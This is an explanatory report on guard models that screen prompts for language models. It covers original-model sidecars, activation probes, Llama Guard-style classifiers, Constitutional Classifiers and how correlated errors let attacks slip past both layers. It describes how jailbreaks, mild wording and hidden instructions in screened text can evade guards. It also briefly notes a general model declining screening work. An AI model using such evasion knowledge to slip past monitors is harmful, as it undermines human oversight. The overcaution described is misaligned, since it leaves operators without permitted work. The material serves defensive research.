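Fine-tuning causes some of a model's harmful answers, and the original can catch these because it still refuses those requests. The fine-tuned model inherits the rest from the original, which would have answered too and so cannot catch them. An original with poor refusals therefore makes a poor guard, however carefully the operator sets it up. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, is an extreme case. In Cao and colleagues' test, its final answers complied with 44% of harmful requests before any further fine-tuning.

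The 0.7% for Llama is optimistic. It applies to plainly worded requests from two public benchmarks, and Guo and colleagues measured 6.2% for the same original model on a different benchmark. None of these requests was a jailbreak. If a jailbreak works on the original, the fine-tuned model inherits the failure and the alarm doesn't go off. This may happen often, because related models tend to err on the same inputs.

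The calculation also assumes that the alarm recognises every kind of non-compliance. The judges in Cao and colleagues' study counted a lecture or a safe alternative as non-compliance, but a list of apology phrases would miss many of these replies. To get close to the cap, an operator would need something like those judges to read the original model's replies, which adds a third model to the system.

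Some operators could repair the fine-tuned model instead, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to undo the effect of 5,000 harmless ones, usually with little loss of ability, although one version lost more than 10 points on a reading test. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data while training GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 of them, the share of answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, still far above the original model's 5.5%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. The two teams used different models and added the examples at different stages, so it is hard to say which result a company should expect. If the repair works, the company doesn't need to run a second model on every prompt. If it works only partly, the original model can still catch some of the harmful prompts that the repaired one would answer.

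### Why not put a probe on the primary model?

If a fine-tuned model's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, an operator could screen prompts with a probe on those activations instead of a second model. Zhao and colleagues propose such a screen, called Latent Guard. It compares the activations at the request's last token with those of known harmful and harmless requests, and classifies the prompt by which group it more closely resembles. Across several kinds of jailbreak, Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues report 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

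A serious objection to using the original model is that a probe takes much less compute, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out, and can also catch some inherited failures. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks suppress refusal even though the model still internally represents the request as harmful, so a probe could flag prompts that the original would answer.

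The operator may not have to train a new probe after every update, either. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

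The most practical obstacle to reading a model's activations is lack of access to its weights. A company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, never receives them. It can still send each prompt to the original model through the same service, as long as the provider offers that model.

A probe may also perform much worse on a company's real traffic than in the tests above. The harmful and harmless requests that Cao and colleagues used for training came from different collections, so the probe could partly rely on differences between the collections. When the team turned to requests from other sources, the probe became less accurate even in the original models. With its threshold unchanged, it flagged the following shares:

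| Requests from new sources | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless but written to look harmful | 1–6% | 47–83% |

At the request's last token, the probe raised few false alarms but missed 49% to 73% of the harmful requests. At the template's last token, where the reading is closer to the model's inclination to refuse, it missed almost none but raised many false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Fine-tuning damages this second reading. On requests from new sources, fine-tuned versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 0.46 of the original separation at that position. The original model still has all of it, so an operator has a reason to keep the original even with full access to the primary model's activations.

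Tsatsos also questions what probes detect. His probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the set containing those prompts, their AUROC was in one case only 0.03 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. He also cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues (not the *SelfDefend* group), which found that probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words, and that simple word counts worked just as well. If a probe mostly detects alarming vocabulary, a harmful request in mild language could get past it.

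In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that after fine-tuning on harmful data, a frozen probe still ranked prompts fairly well, but its old threshold often no longer worked. This is a smaller risk for an operator who knows that the training data were harmless than for a provider who accepts data from strangers.

A company that holds its model's weights and can test a probe on its own traffic is probably better off starting with the probe. The original model is more useful to a company without that access, or to one willing to accept more false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests.

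The two methods can also be combined. The operator could run the original model on the prompt and apply a probe at the template's last token, before the model writes anything. The probe would give a score to compare with a threshold, so the operator would not have to wait for a full answer or search it for apologies. Cao and colleagues did not test this arrangement as a guard, but their results for the original models suggest that it would miss few plainly worded harmful requests. If the operator fine-tuned with LoRA and kept the added weights separate, it would not need a second copy of the model in memory, because switching those weights off restores the original model.

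## Training a companion model to classify prompts

Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning an existing language model on prompts labelled safe or unsafe, so that it writes the right label after each prompt. Because the model writes its verdict, it needs neither a probe nor a list of refusal phrases. It keeps most of what it learned in pre-training but now answers with a few fixed words.

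### The template

The guard receives the user's prompt inside a template. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, gave theirs four parts: the task, a list of forbidden categories, the text to check and the format of the verdict. A shortened paraphrase of the version in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* looks like this:

```
TASK: Decide whether the user's message breaks the policy.

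POLICY
O3 Criminal planning
   Forbidden: helping someone plan a theft or a kidnapping
   Allowed:   explaining how crimes happen, without a usable plan
O4 Illegal weapons
   Forbidden: helping with a weapons crime
   Allowed:   arguing for or against gun ownership

MESSAGE TO CHECK: How do you buy a tiger in America?

VERDICT: Line 1, "safe" or "unsafe".
         Line 2, only if unsafe, the categories broken.
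```

In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks about tigers, and the guard model should label the question "safe". The assistant replies that the user should steal one from a zoo. When the same guard checks that reply, it should write "unsafe" and then "O3". The two checks differ only in how the task is worded.

Some guards, including Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian, output "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether a text breaks a rule. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, lists a separate input format and a separate way of reading the verdict for each guard it tested. An operator who replaces one guard with another therefore has to change the surrounding software too.

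Small changes in format can greatly affect how many attacks a guard catches. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, fine-tuned guards on conversations shortened to a list of the user's messages. Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of the attacks in one benchmark when the list items were marked with hyphens, but 33.6% when they were numbered. NVIDIA's guard did better with numbers. Kim trained on only 779 conversations, which may explain some of this instability.

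### From two logits to a score

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the model settles the verdict in one step, and software can read the two logits instead of waiting for text. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" and *s* the logit for "safe", the normalised score is

score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)).

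Suppose the logits are *u* = 2.1 and *s* = 0.9. Then exp(*u*) is 8.17, exp(*s*) is 2.46, and the score is 8.17 / 10.63 = 0.77. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would block this prompt, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 5.1 and 3.9 would give the same score.

The formula in *ShieldGemma* (2024) has two more settings. A temperature *T* divides the logits, and at *T* = 2 the score in the example falls to 0.65. A constant α, added to the probability of each word, also pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when both words have low probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the plain formula gives 0.75, although other words have 96% of the probability. With α = 0.1, the score is 0.54. Google's published results use *T* = 1 and α = 0, which gives the plain formula.

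A score of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of such prompts are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, of 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard and 0.0875 for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard. Instead of predicting the label from the prompt, LLaDA-Guard measures how well each label would explain the prompt's words. With either model, an operator should choose the threshold by testing it on labelled prompts from real traffic.

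A guard can also produce a separate score for each kind of harm. The operator puts one category in the template, reads the score, and repeats for the next. ShieldGemma works this way and takes the highest score as the overall result, but checking six kinds of harm requires six passes through the model.

### Llama Guard and its successors

Meta started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest of three sizes, to keep running costs low. Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from a public collection of Anthropic's conversations and had a Llama model write answers, some helpful and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled each prompt and answer, producing 13,997 pairs, three quarters of them for training. Of the prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned self-harm.

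A model trained only on the full category list could have ignored the list and learned one fixed definition of harm, so the team varied the list during training. In some examples, they removed categories that the prompt did not violate and left the label unchanged. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

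Other companies then turned their own models into guards:

| Guard | Starting model | Main training material | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama 2, 7B | About 10,500 prompts with answers, labelled by a red team | Safe or unsafe, then categories |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Gemma 2, instruction-tuned, 2B to 27B | 10,500 mostly synthetic examples, each rated by three people | Yes or no |
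| Granite Guardian (2024) | Granite 3.0, 2B and 8B | Human-labelled and synthetic examples | Yes or no |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Qwen3, instruction-tuned, 0.6B to 8B | 1.19 million examples in many languages | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | Practice in labelling content under a supplied policy | Reasoning, then a label from the policy |

Google and IBM both had people label examples that a model was uncertain about. For ShieldGemma, Google selected these using an older Gemma model. In IBM's *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) first had three people label each of 7,000 prompts and answers, then trained an initial version. They ran it on 11,000 unlabelled examples and sent 1,000 of those it was least certain about to the annotators. Granite Guardian also covers faults unrelated to harm, such as an answer that contradicts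 the document it was supposed to summarise.

Qwen3Guard's training set is about a hundred times larger than Llama Guard's, probably too large for people to have labelled in full. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several Qwen models assigned preliminary labels by voting, and these agreed well with a small human-labelled sample. When Qwen3Guard screens prompts for a Qwen chat model, it is related to that model through both its training labels and its weights.

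The Qwen team used disagreement between models to decide which prompts to label "controversial". They divided the data in half and trained two models on each half, varying the mix of examples so that one leaned toward labelling prompts "safe" and the other "unsafe". Each pair then labelled the other half, and any prompt on which the two differed became controversial. Operators can treat these prompts as unsafe in strict mode or safe in loose mode without retraining, though this choice exists only where Qwen's own models disagreed.

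Meta has since moved Llama Guard to newer Llama models. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the third version as a fine-tuned form of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B that classifies content in eight languages. The fourth version belongs to the Llama 4 generation. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it does not replace the original for text prompts. IBM's documentation describes Granite Guardian 3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model that can give its verdict with or without reasoning first. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has added YuFeng-XGuard. It is also based on Qwen3, according to *TRACE*, and accepts categories written by the user.

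Many of the newer guards are small. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) screens prompts and writes its label as text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, checks answers, which requires a new score at every token. Writing out a label each time would be too slow, so the model uses a small classification layer instead.

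### Anthropic's training recipe

The makers of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian started from prompts that somebody had already collected. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, instead started from written rules and had models produce most of the examples. They built input and output classifiers from Claude models to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The input classifier, which works as a sidecar, came about as follows:

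1. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. In the version against chemical weapons, buying restricted chemicals is forbidden, and explaining school chemistry or listing common medicines is permitted.
2. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to help but not to refuse, wrote prompts for all these categories. An ordinary chat model would have declined to write many of the harmful ones. Another model then removed any refusals that had slipped in.
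3. Software varied the prompts by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and applying known kinds of jailbreak. The meaning stayed the same, so each variant kept its label.
4. For the first classifiers, the helpful-only model also invented new attacks. The team dropped this step for the later chemical-weapons classifiers, because the "harmless" examples it produced were too similar to the harmful ones.
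5. The team added a large pool of harmless prompts, collected from contractors instead of from Anthropic's users, to reduce false alarms.
6. They placed each prompt in a template and trained the model to predict the next token. The template breaks off in the middle of a sentence, after "The dialog was", and the next word is either "harmful" or "not".

The last step gives a one-token verdict like Llama Guard's. Sharma and colleagues compared this next-token training with adding a new output layer that produces a score directly. Next-token training worked better for both classifiers, especially the input classifier. They suggest this is because it is closer to pre-training, adds no untrained parameters and lets the template explain the task. They still chose the new layer for the output classifier because it made it simpler to score an answer token by token.

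When the team left out the harmless prompts generated from the permitted categories but kept the general pool of harmless prompts, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. Including them improved robustness by more than 40%. These harmless examples help to catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. An operator raises the threshold until false alarms become rare enough. If a classifier gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, the threshold has to be high, and more attacks score below it.

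A developer can repeat the process after release. In early experiments, the team added permitted categories for topics that a previous classifier had wrongly flagged, and retraining reduced these false alarms. But each policy change requires new synthetic data and another training run.

### Where the policy is kept

An operator can avoid this retraining by leaving the policy out of the weights. There are three common arrangements:

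| Policy | Example | To change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed during training | HaloGuard 1.0, Anthropic's input classifier | Make new labelled data and retrain |
| Read by a trained guard at run time | gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral | Edit the text and test it |
| Given to a general model in its system prompt | Claude Haiku 5.5 as a screen | Edit the text and test it |

The insurer that forbids medical advice would need thousands of labelled customer questions to use the first arrangement, whereas either of the other two would require just a paragraph explaining what counts as advice.

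A guard with a fixed policy also applies its maker's judgement about what to flag. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberately false information about governments and historical events, and another for copyright. The original Llama Guard has neither. An operator can ignore a category it doesn't want, but it can't easily add one that wasn't in the training data.

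Llama Guard falls between the first two arrangements. It was trained on six categories, but operators can replace the list. Inan and colleagues had some success describing new categories in the template, with or without two to four examples of each. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard mainly to read policies. The company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. OpenAI first used the new approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

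*Mistral met en open source Shieldstral*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that Shieldstral takes its policy as a question in ordinary language. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) reports that PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter guard from the company Musubi, reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass. This avoids ShieldGemma's repeated passes.

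*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guard meant to keep a company's confidential material from reaching an AI coding agent. When a programmer submits a prompt, the software intercepts it and sends it to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with the company's policy file as the system prompt. The guard returns a decision and the categories that apply. The company can change what counts as confidential by editing the policy file.

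Any capable chat model can read a policy file too, so specialised training is only worthwhile if it makes the model more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it was right under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, and gpt-oss-120b, the model it was trained from, scored 32.5%. This strict scoring understates both models' accuracy on individual policies. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

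A stronger general model can make up much of the difference. In the same test, gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and on ToxicChat it did slightly better than both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. A company that already pays for such a model may gain little from a specialised one like gpt-oss-safeguard, except that the specialised model is smaller and can run on the company's own computers.

Where the policy rarely changes, training it into the weights probably gives the best results. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet more and more labelled examples in its prompt. It improved but still did not match a smaller model trained on the constitution, and every added example made each check longer. A new or unsettled policy is better kept as text that people can edit, since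 they are likely to rewrite it several times before it does what they want. IBM also accepts custom rules for Granite Guardian but warns that they require testing.

### Guards that reason first

Some guard models generate their reasoning before the verdict. This could help with prompts that have both an innocent and a harmful reading, because the model can consider each before classifying the prompt. ShieldGemma's template also calls for an explanation, but only after the "Yes" or "No", so it can't affect the score.

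Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built a guard called ARBITER from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the model writes the best case that it is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, in up to 24 tokens each. It then compares the two cases in up to 40 tokens, names the stronger one, and writes the label. If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the words in the prompt that justify it.

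The base model wrote the reasoning examples for its own training, so the team did not need a larger model as a teacher. Ordinary training averages the error over all tokens, so a label that follows nearly 90 tokens of reasoning contributes only about 1% of the total. The team therefore averaged the error within each part of the output and added the averages, giving the label and the justifying words a weight of 1, the winner 0.5, and the reasoning and the formatting 0.1 each. A further term, with a weight of 0.2, encouraged the comparison to agree with the correct side.

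They trained versions on three datasets and tested each version on all three. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a guard flags with the share of its flags that are right, and has a maximum of 100. The first column below gives scores for the same base model trained in the ordinary way to write only the final output, without reasoning.

| Trained on | Tested on | No reasoning | Reasoning, ordinary training | ARBITER |
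|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.5 | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 84.0 | 88.9 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 71.9 | 49.9 | 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 73.7 | 71.6 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 70.3 | 76.0 | 73.9 |
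| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 81.3 | 70.8 | 82.2 |

ARBITER beat the version without reasoning in eight of nine tests, by 0.2 to 6.3 points, and lost by 3.2 in the other. The average gain was 1.5 points. Reasoning with ordinary training made the guard worse in eight of the nine tests. Islam and colleagues did not test the new training method without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning. Arguing both sides seems to work better than simply thinking the prompt through, since it scored about one point higher on average when both used the new method.

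On one graphics processor, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as the 0.067 seconds a guard without reasoning took. For most chat services, that is a large slowdown for a gain of 1.5 points. It may be acceptable for a second check on the few prompts that a faster guard has flagged.

The reasoning also may not explain the label. Two people read the reasoning for 200 prompts and found that the final label contradicted the conclusion of the comparison in about 15% of cases. The words that ARBITER cites as evidence are more trustworthy, because deleting them from a flagged prompt made the model less confident that the prompt was unsafe. In one of IBM's examples for Granite Guardian, the user's message gives a social security number, and the model writes six paragraphs, one of which begins by proposing to "brainstorm new ideas", before concluding that the message contains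 personal information.

### One set of weights for both models

A guard with 8 billion parameters takes up about as much memory as a chat model of the same size. LoRA-Guard avoids most of this extra memory use by using the primary model as the guard. It adds a small set of LoRA weights trained for classification, which the system switches on to check a prompt and off to answer it.

LoRA adds few weights because it represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a change of rank 16 requires two tables of 4,096 by 16, which hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. A change of rank 2 requires 1,024 times fewer. According to Kim, LoRA-Guard reduces the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

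LoRA-Guard saves memory but not much computation, because its added weights change the activations and the system has to process the prompt once to classify it and again to answer it. Like a probe, it requires access to the primary model's weights. ARBITER could work the same way alongside an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since Islam and colleagues trained it with LoRA on that model.

### Why classifying avoids the conflict between helping and refusing

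When a chat model receives a harmful request, its training on helpful answers favours a first token that begins to help, while its safety training favours one that begins a refusal. Further fine-tuning on helpful examples can shift the balance towards helping, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

A guard model is trained only to classify prompts, so its training has no conflict between helping users and refusing harmful requests. The correct output for a harmful prompt is just the word "unsafe", and the model earns nothing for assisting the user. It doesn't have to answer harmless prompts either. It should therefore be less susceptible to prompts that make a harmful request seem worth helping with. It also avoids a problem with general models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which sometimes decline to do the screening.

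Sharma and colleagues trained the same classifier from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The version with only pre-training gave a better classifier than the ordinary chat version or a helpful-only version. Their explanation is that the additional training leaves a model with its own idea of harm. A chat model may treat any talk of explosives as harmful, for example, while their constitution forbids only chemical weapons. This problem differs slightly from the conflict between helping and refusing, but the result also suggests that a guard does better without a chat model's habits.

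Google and the Qwen team started from instruction-tuned models for their guards. These models can already follow a template, which probably helps when labelled examples are scarce or the guard has to apply unfamiliar policies. They may also retain earlier behaviour after the new training. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chat model, a use it advises against, and found that it generally declined forbidden requests about as reliably as the original gpt-oss on standard tests. In another test, user messages tried to make the model write a phrase that its system message had forbidden, and the 120-billion-parameter guard passed 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the original.

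A guard that still follows instructions might follow one hidden in the text it is supposed to classify. If the software reads only the scores for "safe" and "unsafe", the guard cannot give the user a harmful answer, but the hidden instruction could still change the guard's verdict.

A classifier also has to balance missing harmful prompts against flagging safe ones. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a guard more permissive about borderline prompts. This tradeoff is easier to control than a chat model's because the developer can change the mix of examples, and the operator can move the threshold, without affecting how well the primary model answers.

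*Safety Reconstructed* argues that training on labels alone also encourages shortcuts, because a model can often get the label right from a few words and ignore the rest of the prompt. The Qwen team tried to prevent this by pairing prompts that look alike, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and one for instructions to make a cake. These pairs stop the guard from treating "make" as a warning sign, but it can still rely on "bomb". To prevent that, the training data would also need harmless prompts about bombs, such as a history student's question about the Blitz.

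## What related models share: abilities and mistakes

If a guard misses a harmful request because it relies on words such as "bomb" to detect harm, another guard made from the same base model with similar training data may well miss it too. But a sidecar can judge only what it understands, and one related to the primary model probably understands most of what the primary does. An operator choosing a sidecar has to weigh this advantage against the risk of shared mistakes.

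### Understanding what the primary understands

Suppose a travel company's assistant can answer in forty languages, but the company screens prompts with a small guard trained on eight. If a user makes a harmful request in Icelandic, the primary model may interpret it perfectly while the guard can barely interpret it at all. Program code, chemical notation and specialist vocabulary can cause the same problem. A sidecar built from the primary model's base can probably process the same languages and formats, because it was pre-trained on the same text.

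This advantage has limits. If a chemical company fine-tunes a model on its laboratory notebooks, that model learns the company's private names for compounds, but the original model screening its prompts does not. Models in the same family can also differ greatly in size, and a small one may understand much less than the primary model.

A sidecar's size seems to matter a good deal. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of training data. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. For input classifiers, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak also shrank as size increased. Differences in lineage cannot explain the trend, since all five models came from one series. This is a reason to choose a capable sidecar, whether or not it is related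 to the generative model.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and the models constructed for the proof are artificial, so it doesn't establish how often any sidecar in use misses harmful prompts.

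If the primary model can interpret inputs that the screen cannot, an attacker can use them to hide a request from the screen. A screen as capable as the primary model could remedy this, but Ball and colleagues object that an operator who had one could use it to answer users and drop the other model. The operator would still have to make sure that the screen itself behaved well.

HiddenLayer's design partly addresses this objection. The customer wants the fine-tuned model's skills and the original model's refusals, and neither model has both.

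### How often both models miss

Sharma and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up.

Let *p*₁ be the share of harmful prompts that the primary model would answer and *p*₂ the sidecar's miss rate. For each prompt, let *A* be 1 if the primary would answer and 0 if not, and let *B* be 1 if the sidecar passes the prompt and 0 if not. The product *AB* is 1 only when both models fail, so its average is the joint miss rate. The formula for this rate follows in three steps:

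1. The covariance of *A* and *B* is the average of *AB* minus *p*₁*p*₂.
2. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)).
3. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the joint miss rate is the product *p*₁*p*₂. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because every prompt that both models miss is one the better model misses.

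Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* and illustrate its limits with error rates of 10% and 5%. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts, of which the primary model would answer 100 and the sidecar would miss 50.

| Correlation between errors | Joint miss rate | Harmful prompts answered, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 5 |
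| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22 |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29 |
| 0.69 (highest possible here) | 5% | 50 |

The result varies tenfold although neither model's accuracy changes. Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations, 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family.

Improving the sidecar can help more than replacing it with an unrelated one. If the correlation stays at 0.36 and the sidecar's miss rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, the joint miss rate falls from 2.9% to about 1.9%. Switching to a sidecar from an unrelated family with the same 5% miss rate lowers the joint rate only to 2.2%. An unrelated sidecar with a miss rate of about 7.7% would do no better than the related one at 5%.

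A low correlation between the two models' errors can be misleading on its own. Cao and colleagues' original Llama model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, and its weakened fine-tuned versions complied with 34% to 59%. If the original were the sidecar and a weakened version the primary model, then in the worst case the primary model would answer every harmful prompt that the sidecar missed. Yet ρ would be only 0.07 to 0.12, because the errors of two models with such different miss rates cannot be strongly correlated.

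Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of the better model's errors that the other model does not repeat. In the example with miss rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of 0.36 gives a coverage of 43%, so the primary model would refuse that share of the harmful prompts the sidecar missed.

### Lessons from redundant software

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. The 2014 survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson as the first large-scale test of whether they do.

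*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification without communicating, and each version was run on a million random test cases. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

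Eckhardt and Lee's theory of why this happens is that some inputs are harder for everyone, so even programmers who never meet tend to fail on the same ones. The same reasoning applies to screens. If every model catches the same 90 of 100 harmful prompts and has an even chance of missing each of the other ten, each model misses 5% on average. Two models with nothing else in common would both miss about a quarter of the ten hard prompts, or 2.5% of the total, which is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.47 even without any shared lineage.

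Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. Such versions can fail together less often if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. So a sidecar from another company helps an operator only if the prompts that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for the generative model.

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They had 23 models write programs in three programming languages and kept the 48 programs that passed a screening test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Guards that apply the same vaguely worded policy could likewise misjudge the same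 borderline prompts.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. A sidecar doesn't vote, since its alarm alone is enough to block a prompt, but it can also be useful despite correlated errors, because it reduces harm whenever it catches a harmful prompt that the primary model would have answered.

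### Shared mistakes in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if the models had chosen at random. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

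Part of this overlap in mistakes came from models being related. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. Two related Llama models, one of which can also read images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on almost 100%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who used brand names to choose an unrelated sidecar could easily have picked that pair.

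Accuracy also mattered after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether two models came from the same company. On the smaller leaderboard, their regression associates a shared company with an increase of only 2.2 points, compared with about 13.5 points when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the team measured agreement beyond chance:

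similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, operators will find it harder to get a sidecar that is both excellent and different from the primary model.

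These studies do not give a value for ρ. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a guard can miss a harmful prompt only by labeling it safe. Two guards that miss the same prompt therefore always give the same wrong label, so the 60% figure has no counterpart for them. The important quantity for screening is how often both models are wrong at once.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without showing them the right answers. The judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the team accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A guard that checks a related model's answers might be too lenient in the same way.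 A sidecar that reads only the user's prompt avoids this bias.

Models with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Both kinds graded essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers against written criteria. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For another, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

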